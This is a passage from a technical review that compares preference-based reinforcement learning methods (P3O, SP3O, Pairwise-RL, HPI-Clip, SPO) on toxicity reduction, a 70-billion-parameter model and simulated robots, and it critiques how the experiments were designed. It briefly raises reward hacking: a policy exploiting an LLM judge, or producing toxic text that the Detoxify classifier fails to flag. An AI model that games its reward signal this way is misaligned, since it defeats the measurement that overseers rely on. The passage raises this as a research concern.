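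The fourth change was to compute probability ratios against the base model instead of the sampling policy, so the clip limits the policy's total drift. These ratios also give slightly more weight to text that training has made more likely.

All three algorithms had better curves with the base model as the reference than with the sampling policy, perhaps because the sampling policy didn't restrain them at all. Each step began with fresh text, and if it then made only one update, every ratio to the sampling policy was exactly 1. In that case, the clip had no effect, the KL penalty had no gradient, and DPO gave every pair the same weight. The comparison then wouldn't show that the base model is the better reference when an algorithm reuses its data.

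Detoxify scored each sentence separately, so a polite sentence that led into an insult could still win its comparison. P3O's comparison would cover the whole continuation, including the insult.

Because Detoxify both guided the training and measured the result, lower scores could reflect either less toxic writing or toxic writing that Detoxify fails to recognise. Wu and colleagues at least used GPT-4 as a second judge. Limiting drift reduces this risk, but neither toxicity nor KL divergence measures whether the text is still sensible or varied. A smaller problem is that Assmus and colleagues smoothed their results with curves that can never turn back upwards, so the plots would hide any renewed rise in toxicity at high drift.

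### Pairwise PPO on a larger model

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance Seed (2025) tested a different way of combining PPO with comparisons on a model with 70 billion parameters. Their method, Pairwise-RL, compares each new answer with a stored answer to the same prompt, called the *anchor*, and trains the policy only on the new answer.

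The judge is a language model that reads both answers and gives a probability that one is better. Such models can favour whichever answer comes first, so Xu and colleagues query the judge in both orders and use the average as the reward. An answer identical to the anchor therefore scores exactly 0.5. The rest is ordinary PPO, with token ratios, a value function and the usual clip.

Like P3O, this method removes the arbitrary shift between prompts, because each reward depends only on a comparison within one prompt. Its reward is a probability, so it levels off as answers improve, unlike P3O's reward difference. With a Bradley–Terry judge, an answer 3 points better than the anchor gets a reward of 0.953, and one 6 points better gets 0.998. The policy therefore gains little from improving an already successful answer, which Xu and colleagues expect to discourage it from exploiting the judge.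 The fixed anchor would be a drawback if preferences were cyclic, since the policy would learn to beat the anchor without regard to which answers beat its own.

The Pairwise-RL paper compares its method with standard PPO, whose reward model scores one answer at a time. On the paper's internal tests, Pairwise-RL had an overall score of 52.3, compared with 50.9 for PPO. The results on eight public tests were mixed.

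| Test | PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with new rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |

Pairwise-RL did better on six of the eight tests, and its average over all eight was about one point higher. The tables have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The tests have known answers or explicit rules, so they usefully complement the automatic judges in the P3O and SP3O experiments.

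These results do not isolate the effect of comparing answers, because the judge of pairs was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model. On familiar kinds of data, the judge agreed with human labels 69.5 per cent of the time and the reward model 65.8 per cent. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4 and 70.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues credit the better judge with the gains in following instructions. They could have isolated the effect by using the ordinary reward model to compute the win probability against the anchor, but they give only the formula for this and no results.

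They also criticise P3O for treating the whole answer as one action, which makes it hard to tell which tokens deserve credit. Their experiments don't include P3O, so this remains an argument. (Their reference for it leads to *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an unrelated method.)

Because Xu and colleagues kept a value function, they had to decide whether it should receive the anchor, which the judge receives but the policy does not. P3O avoids this problem. They worried that including the anchor would bias the updates, although in principle it need not, because the anchor exists before the policy generates its first token and can therefore be part of a baseline. In a test on a smaller model, the value function with the anchor did better in five of six categories, by 2.3 to 3.1 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of accuracy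 in the version without the anchor, which had to learn from scores approximated by a second reward model.

The choice of anchor mattered about as much. The base model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked one as the anchor. The smaller model scored 39.2 overall when the anchor was a single unselected answer. Picking the best of five raised this to 40.7 and the best of thirty to 41.7, but the best of fifty gave only 41.2, perhaps because the reward model's top choices become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. The worst of five gave 40.1, which was still better than a single unselected answer. Xu and colleagues think that an unselected anchor varies too much in quality from prompt to prompt, so the same win probability reflects different answer quality on different prompts. P3O also compares each answer with an unselected one, but it draws a new partner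 each time, so an unusually good or bad partner affects only one comparison.

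## Results on simulated robots

SP3O and HPI-Clip both target long tasks in which actions change the state, and the main evidence for each comes from simulated robots.

### SP3O as the horizon grows

Assmus and colleagues used three robots from Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks: the four-legged Ant, HalfCheetah, and Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through a fluid. They compared SP3O, with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, against online DPO, P3O and the zeroth-order method ZPG, using 100 random seeds for every point on their charts. Each policy started as a random network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training lasted 100 updates, each beginning with ten new trajectories. The table shows how the final policy's average reward per step changed as the horizon grew.

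| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | rose | level | rose |
| Online DPO | rose | fell | fell |
| P3O | level | level | fell |
| ZPG | fell | fell | fell |

Assmus and colleagues conclude that segment preferences become more effective at longer horizons, while methods that compare whole trajectories degrade. The Swimmer results fit this conclusion well, but those for HalfCheetah and Ant fit it only partly. P3O's score stayed level on both robots, SP3O's also stayed level on HalfCheetah, and online DPO's improved on Ant. Ten trajectories contain more steps at longer horizons, so every method had more data there, and a level score means that the extra data brought no gain per step.

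On each robot, SP3O beat all three competing methods at the longest horizon with at least one of its three segment lengths. With 100 seeds, this is unlikely to be luck. But picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results is a form of tuning that wasn't applied to the other methods, and someone with a new robot would have to find the right length first.

The settings for some of the competing methods may also have hurt their results. ZPG tries one random direction per update, so in a hundred updates it could try only a hundred, while HalfCheetah's policy network has about 5,700 parameters. P3O used the same clip range (0.2), learning rate and number of passes as SP3O. If Assmus and colleagues kept the published P3O's single limit for the whole output, the limit per step became tighter as the runs became longer, and a clip range that widened with the horizon would have been fairer.

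SP3O had a disadvantage because it learned from discounted returns, while the test measured undiscounted reward. The simulated evaluator also used undiscounted reward to compare whole trajectories for P3O and online DPO.

### Equal steps, unequal answers

SP3O matched P3O and online DPO in the number of steps shown to the evaluator, but it received far more verdicts. These are the figures for one update at a horizon of 1,000, with 50 verdicts on each pair:

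| Method | Pairs | Verdicts | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O, $L=5$ | 9,000 | 450,000 | 90,000 |
| SP3O, $L=20$ | 2,250 | 112,500 | 90,000 |
| SP3O, $L=50$ | 900 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| P3O and online DPO | 45 | 2,250 | 90,000 |
| ZPG | 25 | 1,250 | 50,000 |

ZPG has fewer pairs because half of its ten trajectories come from the perturbed policy, and it compares those five with the other five.

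The gap in answers between SP3O and P3O widens with the horizon. SP3O gets $45H/L$ pairs per update, so with $L=20$ it has 225 at a horizon of 100 and 2,250 at a horizon of 1,000, while P3O has 45 at both. SP3O's growing lead on Swimmer could therefore come from the extra answers as much as from the shorter segments. Assmus and colleagues don't report either of two tests that would help separate these effects. One is to run SP3O with only 45 pairs of segments. The other is to give P3O 2,500 verdicts on each of its 45 pairs, which would equalise the number of answers at a horizon of 1,000 and reduce the standard error of the return difference estimated from an evenly split vote from 0.28 to 0.04.

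The simulated panel may also have become less useful to the rival methods at long horizons. For the methods that compare whole trajectories, Assmus and colleagues multiplied the difference in return by $10/H$ before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A given difference in average reward therefore produces the same preference probability at every horizon. However, two runs of the same policy tend to have closer average rewards when they are longer, because random variation averages out. If each step's reward varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the typical scaled gap would be 1.4 at 100 steps and 0.45 at 1,000. An estimate of the gap from fifty votes has a standard error of almost 0.3, which is large relative to the gap at 1,000 steps.

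SP3O's multiplier was 0.1 at every horizon on Ant and HalfCheetah. On the same assumption, its typical scaled gap is about 1.0 when much of the run remains, whether the horizon is 500 or 5,000. Real rewards are correlated from step to step, which weakens this effect by an unknown amount. Still, this panel probably found long runs harder to tell apart, whereas an evaluator with fixed expertise would find them easier.

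### What the simulated evaluator knew

The simulated evaluator's score for each segment included the rewards that followed it, which a person would have had to guess. In many cases, these later rewards made up most of the score. For a segment at the start of a 1,000-step run with steady rewards, the 20 visible steps account for 18 per cent of the score on Ant and HalfCheetah, and 3 per cent on Swimmer, where the discount factor was 0.999.

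This also undermines the equal count of steps. With $L=20$ and a horizon of 1,000, the evaluator scored each segment using rewards from about 340 steps on average. Over 2,250 pairs of segments, that is roughly 1.5 million steps, while the official count is 90,000. Discounting makes many of the later steps nearly irrelevant, but the evaluator clearly still used much more information than the clips contained.

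The lookup is also an imperfect forecast. It records how one run continued, which depends partly on luck, whereas SP3O's theory requires the average over all possible continuations. These errors cancel over many runs, so the experiment can't show how well SP3O would work with a viewer whose guesses consistently favour the wrong behaviour.

Assmus and colleagues left out environments in which runs often end early, because they wanted to plot performance against the horizon. This is reasonable, because a horizon of 1,000 steps means little for a robot that falls over after 50. But SP3O remains untested on such robots, where a viewer's guess about the next few seconds matters a great deal.

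The robot tests also lack a rival with a reward model, the obvious alternative when answers are expensive.

### HPI-Clip against SPO

Colaço Carr and colleagues ran HPI-Clip on 13 tasks with ten seeds each. Eleven were the standard tasks of the MuJoCo suite, which includes Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, as well as robots whose runs can end in a fall. The other two tasks replaced the reward with circular preferences. Each run lasted up to 2,048 steps, and training lasted a million steps. They mainly compared HPI-Clip with SPO, which scores whole trajectories. They left out two other algorithms for pairwise preferences because those solve a slightly different problem, with a penalty added to the objective.

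They measured the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final performance. In the main text, they report that HPI-Clip's 95 per cent confidence interval "exceeds or overlaps" SPO's in 12 of the 13 tasks, and conclude that HPI-Clip learns significantly more efficiently. That count can't support the conclusion, because the intervals can overlap whichever method is better. A method with very erratic results would have wide intervals, which could overlap SPO's in all 13 tasks even if the method never did better than SPO.

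The appendix counts wins more strictly, requiring the whole interval to lie above SPO's. The table includes HPI, which replaces the clip with a KL penalty, and a second set of runs in which the algorithms learned their preference margins from data.

| Tasks | Margins | Method | Better than SPO | Overlap | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 standard | exact | HPI-Clip | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 standard | exact | HPI | 6 | 4 | 1 |
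| 11 standard | learned | HPI-Clip | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 standard | learned | HPI | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 circular | exact or learned | either | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seven wins in eleven tasks are good evidence of a real difference, because if two methods were equally good, intervals of similar width would fail to overlap less than 1 per cent of the time. With exact margins, HPI-Clip won on all three of the robots that SP3O used, and its one loss was on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The unclipped version did about as well, so there is little reason to attribute the advantage over SPO to the clip.

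HPI-Clip's wins are limited evidence about learning from preferences. On the standard tasks with exact margins, it was in effect running PPO on the known reward of every step, while SPO had the same information averaged over the run. The test also measures simulator steps, as SP3O's does, and does not count the preference answers each method needs. In a task that always runs to 2,048 steps, SPO needs about 49,000 trajectory comparisons per million steps if it compares each new trajectory with a queue of 100, while HPI-Clip needs about 100 million margins.

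### How SPO was rebuilt, and the circular tasks

Swamy and colleagues originally tested SPO on simulated robots using soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old data much more than PPO does. Colaço Carr and colleagues rebuilt SPO on PPO, so that it differed from HPI-Clip mainly in averaging each score over the run. This comparison isolates the effect of the averaging, but it doesn't show that HPI-Clip would beat the original SAC version of SPO.

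A smaller doubt concerns the learning rate. Colaço Carr and colleagues write that the original SPO used a rate ten times higher than its SAC baseline. They tried a higher rate for PPO on three tasks, found that it hurt performance, and kept the default. But the SPO paper appears to list a rate ten times lower for SPO (0.00003) than for plain SAC (0.0003), so a lower rate would have been more natural to try.

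For the circular tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues had to estimate the optimality gap, which they did by training a fresh PPO opponent to beat the current policy after every 200,000 steps. If the opponent learns badly, the policy looks better than it is, so they also checked the behaviour directly. In one task the ideal policy makes a robot arm's fingertip trace a circle, and in the other it makes a walker divide its time evenly between walking tall, fast and stably. As the estimated gaps shrank, the behaviour moved towards these patterns.

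HPI-Clip and HPI both finished by imitating the average of their earlier policies, and SPO did not. Some of their lead over SPO on these two tasks may therefore come from this final step rather than from scoring individual steps.

The runs with learned margins are closer to real use, but their preference data differed between algorithms. Each algorithm was first run with exact margins (or the true reward, for PPO), and its preference models were then trained on comparisons within 500 trajectories from that run. An algorithm that did well in the first run therefore had better examples for the second. No real project would have such a first run to draw on. Using the same trajectories for every algorithm would have removed this advantage.

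People could conceivably provide this much feedback. At four seconds per comparison, 100,000 comparisons take 111 hours, slightly less human time than SP3O would need for a single update with $L=20$.

### Averaging over more steps

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested whether averaging explains SPO's weaker results. They introduced a *comparison horizon* $T_C$, the number of steps over which the algorithm averages its scores before using them as rewards. When $T_C=1$, each step keeps its own score, which should give HPI-Clip. When $T_C$ equals the length of the run, the algorithm is SPO. In most environments, performance fell as $T_C$ rose.

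A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each step's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a good action raises its own step's score by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no value function, HPI-Clip has to detect that increase against noise from the scores of later steps, which has a standard deviation of about 7. SPO uses the total score for all 2,048 steps, which has a standard deviation of about 45, so it would need roughly forty times as many samples to detect the same action equally well.

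SP3O's results also suggest that one judgement on a long run gives little information about any particular action in it. The $T_C$ test is cleaner evidence that detail helps, because it holds the task and the underlying scores fixed and only blurs the scores. SP3O's test changes the length of the runs, the number of answers and the length of the products of ratios all at once. Its shorter segments also don't isolate an action as $T_C=1$ does, because each segment's score still includes the future. The best segment length on HalfCheetah grew with the budget, so shorter segments were not always better even for SP3O.

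Other results suggest that the benefit of short segments depends on whether the number of questions or the total number of steps is fixed. Swamy and colleagues found that training reward models on snippets instead of whole trajectories helped in some environments and hurt in others. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method that learns a reward model for several objectives at once, fixed the number of questions at 300 per evaluator and tried segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and one step. The method still worked with the shorter segments but did somewhat better with longer ones, perhaps because each answer then covered more behaviour. SP3O's robot tests instead fixed the total number of steps, so shorter segments allowed more answers.

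### Would people give the same feedback?

Neither set of robot experiments used human judges. Assmus and colleagues' evaluators at least disagreed at random, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but there was no disagreement in HPI-Clip's main tests.

SP3O could be tested with less reliable simulated evaluators without using any human time. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies five faults from a 2021 benchmark called B-Pref to every question. Its simulated evaluator gives more weight to the end of a clip, chooses partly at random, makes outright mistakes, skips pairs in which neither clip is informative, and declares ties. The first fault would be especially relevant because SP3O relies on the evaluator to value the whole segment and its future correctly.

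Real people also need to see enough of the behavior they are judging. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses human preferences between complete drives of 2,040 to 12,407 steps in a racing game. It tests how much of each drive is needed to reproduce a measure of agreement with those preferences. Excerpts of 500 steps or more gave results comparable to the full drives, and shorter ones matched them less well. This suggests that short excerpts left out some of what people cared about, but it doesn't show that people would judge a 50-step clip badly, because they had judged whole drives. HPI-Clip's margins compare single moments, which show a viewer even less than a short excerpt does.

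The number of labels SP3O needs is also a concern. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants rated 274 clips of two robots in a session of about an hour. In the human tests in *CLARIFY* (2025), a study of ambiguous comparisons, the researchers themselves supplied 20 or 100 labels per training run. SP3O at $L=20$ would use up 100 labels on its first two pairs.

People may also want something other than a high return. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward printed above it to help with close calls. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. A policy trained on their answers might please them more than SP3O's or HPI-Clip's but earn less reward, which would be a failure by the measures used in the SP3O and HPI-Clip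 papers.
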